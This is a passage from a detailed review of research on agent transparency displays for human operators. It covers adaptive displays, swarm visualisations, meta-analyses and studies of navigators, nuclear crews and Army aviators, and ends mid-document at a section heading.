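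When students could choose the display, they were no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice than with either fixed display. They accepted more correct plans than with the fixed low display, and not significantly fewer than with the fixed high one. In the experiment with 73 students, they accepted 88 per cent of correct plans with the low display, 91 per cent with a choice and 92 per cent with the high display. They got most of the high display's benefit in accepting correct plans while opening it on about two missions in five. But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong plans.

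One possible reason is that a mission's difficulty does not reliably indicate whether the advice is wrong. A mission looks hard when two scores have equal weight or when several symbols lie on the vehicles' paths. But the Recommender could overlook a storm even on a mission that looked easy, and a student who kept the low display would not see that the storm was missing from the calculation.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest giving people a difficulty score based on their own past performance. This could help those who misjudge what they find hard, but it would not reveal a mistake on an easy mission. The researchers are reluctant to conclude that students asked for too little. Because students tended to choose the high display on harder missions, comparing their accuracy with and without it would not show how much the display helped.

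Having to choose may also add to workload. The 73 students rated their workload higher after the missions with a choice than after those without one, although only half as many missions had a choice. The 88 students rated their workload after every mission, and their ratings did not differ significantly.

### A controller that estimates trust and workload

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a controller that chooses which display the operator sees. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the relevant state is hidden. The hidden state is the operator's trust and workload, which the controller infers from the operator's behaviour.

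Participants searched 15 simulated buildings per mission, some of which contained gunmen. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour. The low-transparency display showed the robot's report and recommendation. The medium-transparency display added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors had detected, and the high-transparency display also included seven thermal images from inside the building. The robot was right 70 per cent of the time.

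| Part of the model | In this task |
|---|---|
| **States** | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| **Actions** | The recommendation, whether the robot's previous recommendation was right, and the display level |
| **Observations** | Whether the participant agrees with the robot, and how long they take to respond |
| **Reward** | The negative of the time lost through the choice of armour and through slow responses |

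The controller can set only the display level. The recommendation and the previous result count as actions because they also affect trust and workload.

Akash and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from an online study in which 196 people did one mission with each display. The controller then repeats three steps, illustrated here with invented numbers and for trust alone, since that is easiest to follow.

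1. **Predict.** The controller starts with a 50 per cent belief that trust is high. With the current display, a person with high trust has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it, and a person with low trust has a 30 per cent chance of gaining it. The predicted probability of high trust is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55 per cent.
2. **Update.** The participant agrees with the robot. People with high trust agree 90 per cent of the time and people with low trust 20 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is (0.55 × 0.9) ÷ (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2), or about 85 per cent.
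3. **Choose.** Suppose the low display would cost 90 seconds over the rest of the mission if trust is high and 60 if it is low, while the high display would cost 70 and 80. At a belief of 85 per cent, the expected costs are 85.5 seconds for the low display and 71.5 for the high one, so the controller shows the high display. At the original 50 per cent, both would have cost 75.

The real controller does this for trust and workload together and compares all three displays. It approximates future costs by assuming that the hidden state will become visible after the next action.

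### What the controller is trying to achieve

Light armour costs 3 seconds in a safe building but 23 in one with gunmen, because of an injury penalty. Heavy armour always costs 7. The total reward combines this cost with the response time:

Reward = −[ζ × armour time + (1 − ζ) × response time]

The weight ζ (zeta) sets how much the choice of armour matters compared with speed. Akash and colleagues tried 0.50, 0.91 and 0.95. At 0.50, the controller never used the high-transparency display, because the thermal images took too long to examine. At 0.91 and 0.95, it used that display when it estimated a very high probability that trust was high.

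Given these time losses, the controller does not always save time by calibrating trust to the robot's reliability. Gunmen were equally likely to be present or absent, so a person who always followed a recommendation of light armour would lose 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), compared with 7 if they wore heavy armour. A person who rejected a recommendation of heavy armour would lose 17 seconds on average. Because the controller uses trust only as a means of saving time, it benefits from lower trust in recommendations of light armour and higher trust in recommendations of heavy armour, although the robot is equally reliable in both cases.

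### How people did with it

Akash and colleagues tested the controller on 197 more people, again online. Among the fixed displays, the high one led to the best choices of armour, but people responded faster with the low and medium ones. All three versions of the controller fell between the fixed low and high displays on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, people chose armour better than with the fixed medium display but responded more slowly.

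A designer can therefore use ζ to trade accuracy against speed, but none of the versions was best at both. The experiment also cannot show that estimating trust helped, because it did not include a random schedule with the same mix of displays. Such a schedule would probably also produce results between those of the low and high displays, since it would show each of them some of the time.

The estimates of trust and workload are also questionable. In the fitted model, people with high trust agree with the robot about 98 per cent of the time and people with low trust disagree more than 99 per cent of the time, so "trust" is nearly the same as agreement. The model treats slow responses as evidence of high workload, even when the display contains seven images to examine. The controller therefore estimates high workload and high trust for a participant who studies the images carefully and then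 agrees.

A deeper problem is that the model does not let agreement depend on whether the robot's current recommendation is right. In signal detection terms, it represents how readily people agree (c) but not how well they distinguish correct from wrong advice (d′). The thermal images might help mainly by showing people which recommendations to reject, but the controller cannot account for that benefit when it chooses a display.

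### Estimates from the body

A controller can infer little from an operator's behaviour when the operator has nothing to accept or reject, as when a soldier walks beside the squad robot, but sensors could provide more information. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, brain activity, eye movements and mouse clicks from 12 people who supervised a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. The participants rated their trust as they worked, and the researchers built a model to predict those ratings from the recordings. The model had a predictive score (Q²) of 0.64 on trials not used to build it, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers did not test it on new people, so it may need earlier data from each operator.

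In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025), ten students watched a simulated robot arm place blocks while a 62-electrode cap recorded their brain activity. They moved a slider whenever their trust changed. Measures of how activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together predicted these ratings better than signal strength alone. The researchers built a separate model for each student.

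Neither experiment changed the display in response to the trust estimate. Bales and colleagues suggest that a future agent could use such estimates to decide when to explain itself. The agent would also need a good estimate of its own reliability, because high trust is a problem only when the agent is likely to be wrong.

Researchers have come closer to adapting automation than to adapting explanations. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a simulator that was meant to hand tasks back to controllers when their vigilance fell. In this mode, it also highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles since the controller last looked at it. The highlighting directs attention to traffic but does not reveal any more of an agent's reasoning.

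The US Army's aeromedical laboratory avoided physiological signals when it built a similar system. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) consider it technically infeasible for now to turn such noisy signals into reliable actions. Their system calculates workload from the tasks the pilot is facing. When workload crosses a threshold, the system takes over a task or suggests doing so.

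### Following the mission phase

Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding most information about the automation during demanding phases, and showing it in training, in quieter phases or when a pilot asks. This rule doesn't require an estimate of the pilot's mental state, and pilots can learn it beforehand, so a change in the display would not surprise them.

The recommendation is based on a study of 24 Army aviators who did four simulated cockpit tasks at once. In some sessions, an extra panel showed their estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act. Vogl and colleagues conclude that this panel raised workload and reduced situation awareness.

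The report's averages support this only in part. Workload ratings on the NASA-TLX were about 61 out of 100 with and without the panel. Comprehension scores were lower with the panel, at 70 per cent compared with 78 per cent without it. But prediction scores were much higher with the panel, at 63 per cent compared with 29 per cent, although the report says hiding it improved prediction. Multitasking also appears to have been better with the panel, once the reversed scoring is taken into account. These contradictions make the report a weak basis for hiding information from pilots.

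The experiment also did not test a phase rule, because the panel was either present or absent for a whole ten-minute session. The panel did not explain a proposed plan, so the results provide little evidence about hiding an agent's reasons for a plan. If the harbour display hid those reasons whenever a suspicious craft approached, the operator would lose them when a bad plan could do the most damage.

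### What a changing display costs

People need practice to read a detailed display quickly, and they get less of it when the details are shown only some of the time. After 50 missions, an operator who opens the fuller display on two missions in five has used it 20 times instead of 50. This could matter a good deal, since the benefits of the fixed high display in the 2025 experiments appeared mainly in students' later missions.

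Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that switching between displays may also disrupt people's strategies, because they have to keep shifting their attention between sources of information. In unpublished data, the researchers found that people with better control of their attention gained more from the fuller display.

Akash and colleagues' controller sometimes changed the display rapidly between buildings. They had trained its model only on missions in which the display stayed the same, so the model could not predict how these changes would affect trust or workload. They acknowledge that the effect may not be negligible, and suggest retraining the model on data from changing displays.

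A milder intervention would prompt the operator without changing the display. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes a message that appeared when participants' trust was inappropriate and told them to take their time and check the information on the screen carefully. Such a message still interrupts operators, but the information stays where they learned to find it.

Hiding details can also leave the operator unsure why one is missing. If the Recommender's display sometimes dropped symbols to save space, a missing storm symbol could mean that the aid had overlooked the storm or that the display was in its shorter form. The harbour display could avoid this by shortening its list of constraints to a single line in the same place, such as "4 constraints used, weather data 2 hours old". The operator could still see that the weather report was old, and open the list if there was time.

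## Showing what a robot swarm is doing

A robot swarm consists of many robots that follow local rules, such as keeping a set distance from their neighbours, and a person supervises them as a group. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, explains that the group's behaviour emerges from these rules and that no single robot is aware of it. The harbour display can shorten its list of constraints to one line because a single planning agent holds that list, and RoboLeader could report a plan for its whole team, but a swarm may have no robot that holds such a list or plan.

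The operator can't follow every robot either. *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* cites evidence that people's performance drops once they control more than six or seven objects individually, and that they manage the state of a whole swarm better than they manage individual robots. Operators therefore usually steer the group. According to *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), they can broadcast a command to all the robots, select a subgroup, adjust the settings of the robots' rules, or control a few leaders that the others follow.

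### Intent and reasoning without a planner

In a flocking swarm, each robot moves away from neighbours that are too close, moves towards those that are too far away, and otherwise matches their direction. If the operator orders the flock to head north, "intent" could mean the direction the operator ordered, each robot's current target direction, or the direction the group will eventually settle on. These can all differ if the robots' estimates of their own headings are wrong, so an arrow labelled "intent" is ambiguous unless the operator has learned which direction it shows.

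Other swarms choose between options. In some designs, which copy honeybees looking for a nest, robots explore possible sites, return to a hub and recruit others to the sites they rate highly. The closest thing to an intent is the number of robots that support each site, and the closest thing to a reason is the value the robots have measured at each site, along with the rule that turns support into a choice. If 60 out of 200 robots support Site A, 50 support Site B and 90 are undecided, a display that reads "Swarm prefers Site A" is accurate but doesn't show how easily the result could change.

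Current positions and support fit Level 1 of the SAT model, and a forecast of the swarm's position or choice fits Level 3. Level 2 is the hardest to provide. The robots' rules explain little, because every robot follows the same rules whether the swarm stays together or splits in two. An operator would learn more from a message that names the cause, such as "Group split after the headland blocked radio contact".

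### What to draw

Designers have several ways to show a swarm, and each leaves something out.

| Display | What the operator sees | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Every robot** | A dot for each robot, perhaps with its heading and battery charge | The overall pattern, when there are hundreds of dots |
| **Summary shape** | The swarm's centre, and an ellipse for its spread | Gaps, separate groups and stray robots |
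| **Density or flow** | Shading for the number of robots in each area, or arrows for their average movement | Faults in single robots, and opposite movements that cancel out |
| **Collective decision** | The number of robots that support each option | The robots' positions, and why support is changing |
| **Predicted shape** | Where the swarm will be after a set time | Mistaken assumptions behind the forecast |

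A designer may need to combine summary displays with views of individual robots. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that heatmaps and other summaries can reduce workload, but operators often still need to look at individual robots, for example to diagnose a fault.

### A centre with no drones

Suppose 100 drones are searching a straight stretch of coast for a missing swimmer. Fifty are at the harbour mouth, at 0 km, and fifty are at a headland, at 10 km. Their average position is 5 km, where there are no drones. An operator who sees only this average could conclude that the drones are searching there.

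Adding the spread partly reveals the problem. Every drone is 5 km from the centre, so the standard deviation of their positions is also 5 km, far too large for a compact group. But drones spaced evenly along about 17 km of coast, around the same centre, would have the same standard deviation and produce an identical ellipse, even though there would be about six drones on every kilometre of that stretch, including the beach.

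A density display would show the gap immediately. So would a separate summary for each group, such as "50 drones at 0 km, 50 at 10 km", provided the software can identify the groups. If it counts all drones in radio contact as one group, a few drones relaying messages between the harbour and the headland would merge the two summaries back into one.

Averages also hide rare but important events. If one drone out of 100 detects the swimmer, a summary of what the swarm has found will barely change. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on using swarms in emergencies, points out that sensing and display determine who appears as a person in need, a responder or a threat. The display therefore needs a separate marker for the possible swimmer, however it summarises the drones.

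### Can a summary replace the dots?

Summaries have worked well in some controlled comparisons. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, asked people to predict what a swarm would do next. People predicted as accurately when they saw only a centre and an ellipse as when they saw full information about the swarm. They predicted less accurately with two displays that showed only a small subset of robots, chosen as leaders.

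A summary also needs less data, which matters when radio links are poor. In Nunnally, Walker and colleagues' *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, 25 participants guided 30 simulated robots in a search for six coloured targets. Each participant used three displays:

- With low bandwidth, only one robot at a time could report its position, and the screen kept the last 21 reports.
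- With medium bandwidth, the robots combined their data, and the screen showed their average position, an ellipse for their spread, and how much their headings differed.
- With high bandwidth, every robot reported its position twice a second.

The researchers conclude that participants did as well with the summary display as with the one showing every robot, and worse with the low-bandwidth display. But their statistics cover how well the robots stayed in contact and how many commands participants sent, not how many targets participants placed correctly. The low-bandwidth display was both less complete and slower to update, so its poor result may be due to old information rather than missing robots.

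The summary in this experiment was better than a bare ellipse because it showed whether the robots had agreed on a direction. Smaller groups that broke away could also send their own updates, which would have revealed the split along the coast.

Summaries don't suit every task. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which abstract displays did worse than displays of individual robots when the task was to reach some places and avoid others. An ellipse representing the swarm may not show which robots are about to enter an area they should avoid.

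### Four groups of 200 drones

Roundtree and colleagues then compared displays for a swarm that makes decisions. Each participant supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group had to move its hub twice, each time to the most valuable site within 500 metres. The drones explored sites, reported their value at the hub and recruited other drones. They committed to a site when 30 per cent of the group supported it, and the group moved when support reached 50 per cent.

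The participant could send ten more drones to investigate a site or tell the group to abandon one. Once a site had 30 per cent support, the participant could order the group to move there without waiting for more support.

One display showed all 800 drones as moving dots, coloured by what they were doing. The other showed one icon for each group. Each icon's four sections grew brighter as more drones were exploring, supporting a site, committed to a site or moving. The icon for each site showed its value in green and its support in blue. Both displays had pop-up windows with exact figures. Twenty-eight people used each display.

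| | Every drone | Group icons |
|---|---|---|
| **Best site chosen, all decisions** | 75% | 88% |
| **Best site chosen, hard decisions** | 66% | 81% |
| **Average time per decision** | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| **Perception questions answered correctly** | 59% | 92% |
| **Comprehension questions answered correctly** | 72% | 88% |
| **Prediction questions answered correctly** | 65% | 90% |
| **Overall workload (NASA-TLX)** | 62 | 57 |

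The researchers report statistically significant differences in decisions, speed and awareness, but not in overall workload. But participants who used the icons rated mental demand significantly higher.

In simulations without an operator, the groups chose the best site about 74 per cent of the time and took 4.8 minutes per decision. People who saw every drone were therefore faster than the groups alone but hardly more accurate, while accuracy with the icons was about 14 points higher. Roundtree and colleagues describe even the smaller gain as highly significant, but they seem to have compared single decisions, each scored as 0 or 100, with simulation scores averaged over several decisions.

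An important weakness of the comparison is that the two displays come from separate experiments at different universities. Participants were not randomly assigned to a display, so differences between the participants or the procedures could explain part of the result. The displays also differed in more than the dots, since only one had icons showing how much support each site had.

The pop-up windows may also explain much of the awareness scores. Sixteen of the 24 questions relied on information in those windows, and participants who used the icons tended to keep more of them open. These participants may have needed to look up exact figures more often, which then helped them answer the questions.

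In both experiments, some drones got lost when their hub moved, so they never received later orders. If the participant told the group to abandon a site, a lost drone might keep exploring it, and the display would still show some support for the site. The researchers think this led some participants to send the order again, although once was enough. They suggest showing zero support as soon as the participant gives the order. That would stop the repeated orders but hide the lost drones. A message such as "Site abandoned, 3 drones out of contact" would avoid both problems.

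The best display may also depend on how the swarm makes decisions. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up analysis by the same team, combined the two displays with two sets of decision rules. Under one set, the swarm could not build a consensus without the operator. No combination was best on every aspect of transparency.

### When to leave the swarm alone

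Operators also need to know when to leave a swarm alone. "Neglect benevolence" is the idea that waiting for a while after a command can improve the result, because the robots need time to settle.

Suppose an operator orders four drones north, but their compasses are imprecise. They set off 40° left of north, 10° left, 20° right and 50° right. Each drone then averages its direction with those of its neighbours, and if all four are in contact, they settle on 5° right of north. An operator who sees only the scattered first headings may resend the order. This gives every drone a new error and restarts the averaging, by which time some of them may have drifted too far apart to correct one another.

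In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 participants guided 40 simulated robots around an open area containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it together. Each participant worked without a communication delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted each robot's position 20 seconds ahead.

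| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Targets found** | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| **Commands sent** | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| **Connectivity of the swarm** | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots are linked to their neighbours. A well-connected swarm agrees on a direction faster and is less likely to break up. The delay made participants wait to see what each command had done, so they sent fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence. The evidence is indirect, because the delay also gave participants old information, and they found fewer targets despite the better connectivity.

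The predictive display recovered about two thirds of the targets lost to the delay, and the number found did not differ significantly from the number found without a delay. The researchers conclude that prediction removed the harm caused by the delay. But they do not report a test that directly compares delayed performance with and without prediction, and a non-significant difference among 21 people does not establish that performance was the same.

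Waiting isn't always the right advice, either. In the bandwidth experiment by Nunnally and colleagues, the swarm was better connected when participants sent more commands, even though they had been told that a new command could break up the swarm if the robots had not yet agreed on a direction. Participants tended to pick destinations near the swarm's centre, which drew the robots together. In the delay experiment, a new heading could not do this because it gave only a compass direction, and participants had a separate command for keeping the robots together. A display that locked the controls for 30 seconds after each command would therefore block some helpful commands, as well as urgent ones, such as an order to stop before the drones cross a helicopter's path.

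A better display would show how far the swarm has settled. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to time their commands almost optimally, and that displays can help by showing the robots' progress towards agreement. Software could also calculate when to act. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for one class of mathematical models and gave an algorithm for finding the best time to act.

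Real swarms may not fit those models, so a display might have to estimate. The 2018 survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* suggests basing the estimate on the time since the last command, how closely the robots' direction matches the order, and how well they stay together. The drones' display could then show "Headings within 15° and still converging", which gives the operator a reason to wait but leaves the decision to them.

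### A general architecture

Hepworth and colleagues (2021) proposed an architecture for transparency and trust between people and swarms. It treats transparency as a combination of explainability, interpretability and predictability that supports the operator's situation awareness. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes the work as building on the SAT model's principles. Hepworth's group later added an ontology, a shared set of defined terms, so that people and agents could exchange information.

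Separating these properties is useful because a swarm can have one without another. An operator may predict a flock well after learning from experience that it takes half a minute to settle, yet not know why it turned east. Someone who knows every local rule may still be unable to predict what 100 robots will do together. A designer can use the architecture to check whether a display supports both explanation and prediction, but the architecture is a proposal, not evidence that a particular display improves decisions.

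### Field exercises and workload

The largest demonstrations of swarm control come from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. It aimed to launch 250 aerial and ground vehicles (Brown, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*). One team tested its system at five urban training ranges over four years. The team used one exercise to find out whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023).

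An exercise like this tests the vehicles, radios, software and operator together under realistic conditions. It cannot show how much the display contributed, because no second group does the same mission with a different display. An operator could also command 150 vehicles without understanding what they are all doing or finding the work manageable.

The exercises did reveal problems that a display should help with. Brown's team analysed congestion, in which vehicles blocked one another and could not complete their assignments. A summary shape could look stable while many of the vehicles inside it were stuck, so an operator would also need a count of blocked vehicles. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a simulator built for OFFSET that showed each rover separately instead of summarising the group. Its panels gave each rover's network address, battery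 level and detections, beside a map of the rovers' positions. This makes a flat battery easy to find, but with 150 vehicles the operator would have a long list to read.

Hunt and colleagues measured workload under more controlled conditions, in two online experiments with 34 people in total. Participants watched seven-second clips, each showing 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones changed from clip to clip, as it might when drones fail or join a mission.

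When the number of drones rose by two or four between clips, participants tended to rate their workload the same as or lower than when the previous clip had shown the same number. When it fell by two or four, they tended to rate their workload the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. This pattern disappeared with changes of eight or more, but participants identified the missing drone less accurately after a large increase.

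Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could add drones gradually, and use large changes to "shock" operators out of the leftover workload. Adding drones gradually is reasonable to test further, although the article reports averages and error bars without significance tests. Using large changes has little support, because the researchers predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level, found that the differences shrank, and still counted this as confirmation.

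The task was also much simpler than supervising a swarm. The researchers acknowledge that software could report most missing drones automatically, leaving the operator to assign tasks and deal with new problems. Every participant saw the drones individually, so the experiments do not show whether a group summary would make changes in swarm size easier to handle.

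## What the pooled evidence shows, and how far it holds for trained operators

Most experiments on agent transparency tested between 20 and 200 people, usually students, on one task with one set of displays. Reviewers have combined these experiments to find which results recur, but have reached quite different conclusions, partly because they compared the experiments in different ways.

### From five studies to 81

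Bhaskara's 2017 report covered the five studies that had compared levels of transparency in autonomous systems by then. Four were the IMPACT, convoy and squad-robot studies. In the fifth, which Wright's group published in 2015, participants chose routes for simulated soldiers and tried to use as few resources as possible. In the first experiment, the amount of information made no difference. In the second, which added a robot to the team, participants who saw reasons used less fuel than those with the basic display, but those who also saw predictions used more than those who saw only the reasons. Participants with either of the fuller displays also spent longer at each checkpoint.

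Bhaskara concluded that showing operators an agent's reasons generally improved performance, while further information did not reliably improve it and sometimes made it worse. Most of the studies found no effect on response time or workload, and the results for trust and usability were inconsistent. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft followed with a journal review in 2020. It also covered five studies and organised them by the SAT model, according to Rajabiyazdi's *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023).

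Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a wider review, published online in 2022 and in print in 2024. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir searched systematically for controlled experiments relevant to safety-critical work and found 17. They grouped these by whether the person responded to an agent's proposals, supervised agents or only monitored them. The overall trend favoured transparency, which looked most promising for people who responded to proposals or supervised. Their awareness and performance improved without additional workload. However, the results varied with the task, the kind of agent, and how well the designers had built the extra information into the main display.

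These were all narrative reviews, which compare results without calculating an average effect. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) analysed 81 studies statistically in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Researchers have since cited this work and the 2020 review as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. But Rajabiyazdi describes the meta-analysis's statistical claims about performance, workload, trust and awareness as partial, and notes that it does not specify its basis for comparing studies.

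That basis matters because the displays vary widely. A designer could not learn what a battery forecast or a confidence label does from the average of their effects.

### An average that might be zero

Rajabiyazdi tried to make the comparison fairer. She started with 660 articles on transparency and another 629 from their reference lists, and kept 46 experiments. Of these, 38 measured trust, 30 task performance, 24 workload and only 12 situation awareness, although in the SAT model transparency works through situation awareness. She then separated experiments that added one type of information from those that added two or more.

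In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled the ten comparable studies that measured how adding a single type of transparency information affected task performance. The results do not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average. The true effect could still be positive in some of the ten settings and negative in others, or the pool could be too small to detect a modest average gain.

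Even if transparency clearly improved performance on average, it might not do so in the next system. Suppose the average improvement is 0.3 standard deviations, but the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.35. About 95 per cent of settings would then have effects between −0.4 and +1.0, and transparency would make performance worse in roughly one setting in five. Rajabiyazdi recommends calculating this range, called a prediction interval, because designers need to know what effect to expect in a new system.

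Her analysis is incomplete because some experimenters reported too little data to include, and she had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones. Correcting for this bias would probably make the average less favourable to transparency.

The favourable reviews do not independently confirm one another, and neither do the sceptical ones. Reviews of the same literature tend to share experiments, so a result from IMPACT can support more than one of them. The sceptics are also connected, since Rajabiyazdi belonged to a research group led by Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, who produced the nuclear evidence discussed below.

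### How consistent are the results?

The table covers the reviews and the experiments described so far, as well as the studies of professionals that follow.

| Outcome | Favourable results | Null or unfavourable results | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Better choices in IMPACT; more correct advice accepted in the Australian task; fewer wrong detours accepted when RoboLeader gave its reason | Little or no gain in rejecting wrong advice in the Australian task; most of the convoy benefit lost with the fullest message; no clear average gain in Rajabiyazdi's ten studies | Mixed, and dependent on what the display adds and how the agent fails |
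| **Awareness** | Better for navigators, and for squad-robot participants who saw predictions | No clear gain in the first squad-robot test or on the convoy comprehension questions | Mixed, with few studies |
| **Decision time** | Faster correct decisions in the Australian task | Slower in the second IMPACT experiment and for navigators who saw reasoning; no clear change in the first IMPACT experiment or the convoy | Inconsistent even in direction |
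| **Workload** | Slightly lower ratings in the Australian task | No significant change in most other experiments | Rarely a detectable rise, but little proof that there was none |
| **Trust** | Higher in the Australian task and with some IMPACT and squad-robot displays | Lowest in the convoy group that made the best decisions; no reliable change among Army aviators | Inconsistent, and higher trust is not always better |

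The favourable results come disproportionately from the Australian task, including *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, in which the fuller display improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust. Taken alone, studies of that task suggest that a transparent display saves time, while the research on navigators suggests the opposite.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed the evidence for the SAT model specifically and concluded that it was too inconsistent to validate the model. They also cite a robot path-following experiment by Guznov and colleagues (2020), in which transparency had no effect on awareness and changed only some dimensions of workload. Their conclusion is fair if validation means showing that each added level produces the predicted improvement. It matters less if the model is used as a checklist,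 since not every item has to help in every task.

### Navigators and an autonomous ship

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional navigators to interpret an autonomous system that steers ships clear of collisions and shallow water. The researchers built 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four displays that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

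The researchers prepared the display more carefully than most. They observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information supervisors need, then developed the interface in workshops with five. This is close to the task analysis that Sanneman and Shah recommend, and it makes the result better evidence about a well-designed display than about transparency in general.

Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without a detectable rise in workload. Complex traffic reduced their awareness overall, but with more transparency they still understood the system's reasoning well. This is encouraging because a supervisor is most likely to need help in a crowded channel.

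However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display showed its reasoning. This slowdown is among the effects on "task performance" reported in the dissertation's summary, so those effects were not all improvements. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care with such displays when time is critical. A navigator on a fast patrol boat in a harbour may not have time for the extra reading, though one on a ship several miles from a crossing vessel may.

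The navigators also only interpreted the system and did not run a ship with it for a watch. The experiment shows that professionals can understand more of an agent's reasoning when they see it. It doesn't establish how often they would stop a bad manoeuvre, or whether they would keep reading the display after weeks of good manoeuvres.

### Nuclear crews

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in conditions closer to real work. Licensed operating crews took part in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and the behaviour of the whole plant.

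The first two experiments made the automation in individual parts of the plant visible, including controllers, protections and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions are met. The crews performed better as a result. In the third, an agent took control and carried out operating procedures while dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but the crews' performance did not improve.

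This result is awkward for the SAT model because the third experiment is the one that most resembles supervising an agent. According to Rajabiyazdi's summary of the study, participants performed worst when information disclosure accompanied more capable automation, although their trust was calibrated. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 simulator experiment, covered in the same article, as a demonstration that showing the automation's inner workings can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

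A plausible explanation is that the two kinds of information take the operator different amounts of work to use. Suppose a pump won't start because an interlock requires a valve to be open. A symbol beside the pump can show this at a glance, and the operator knows what to do. But an agent halfway through a 40-step procedure has to show which step it has reached, why it skipped two others and what it will do next. The operator then has to relate this to pumps and valves shown on other screens.

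The experiments can't confirm this explanation, because the automation in the third experiment both did more and had its information shown on dedicated displays. Van de Merwe's review suggests that the dedicated displays could matter, since results varied with how well designers had integrated the information into the main display. A direct test would show the same procedure agent's progress to some crews on a separate screen and to others beside the equipment it was operating.

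Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle to agents, but they do not recommend hiding automation. Skraaning and colleagues later used Boeing's 737 MAX as an example of what can happen when designers hide it. The aircraft had software that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing treated the software as a fail-safe background function and left it out of the flight manual and the pilots' transition training. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots fought a system they could not understand. As a counterexample, Skraaning and colleagues cite electronic stability control in cars, which works silently and saves many lives. Drivers would gain little from watching it. The case for showing automation is therefore strongest when a person may have to step in after it fails.

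### Army aviators

The newest study of professionals, by Vogl and colleagues, reports that showing 24 Army aviators a panel about their automation raised workload. The averages cast doubt on this conclusion, and the individual tests do not support it either. Only two of the ten workload measures differed significantly between the displays, and the aviators did better with the panel on both. Multitasking efficiency averaged 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it, and the score for responding to warning lights was about 67 with the panel and 65 without it.

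The researchers had reversed these scores so that a higher number meant more workload, which may explain why they read an improvement as a decline. Their main test combined many measures. Such a test can show that two conditions differ, but researchers have to look at the averages to see which was better.

The study found a larger and clearer effect from who decided to automate a task than from the display. In some sessions the aviators chose whether to hand a task to the automation, and in others the system took it from them. They answered 84 per cent of comprehension questions correctly when they chose, compared with 64 per cent when the system did. Part of this difference may be due to a question about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which is easier to answer for someone who switched the automation on. Still, the result suggests that operators can learn what an agent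 is doing by authorising it as well as by reading about it.

The aviators averaged about 2,590 flight hours, but this experience may not have helped them much, because they performed a generic set of four laboratory tasks. To qualify, they only had to score 60 per cent on each task in training. They were experts in flying but fairly new to the system they supervised, and the navigators were presumably fairly new to theirs.

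### Why the results diverge

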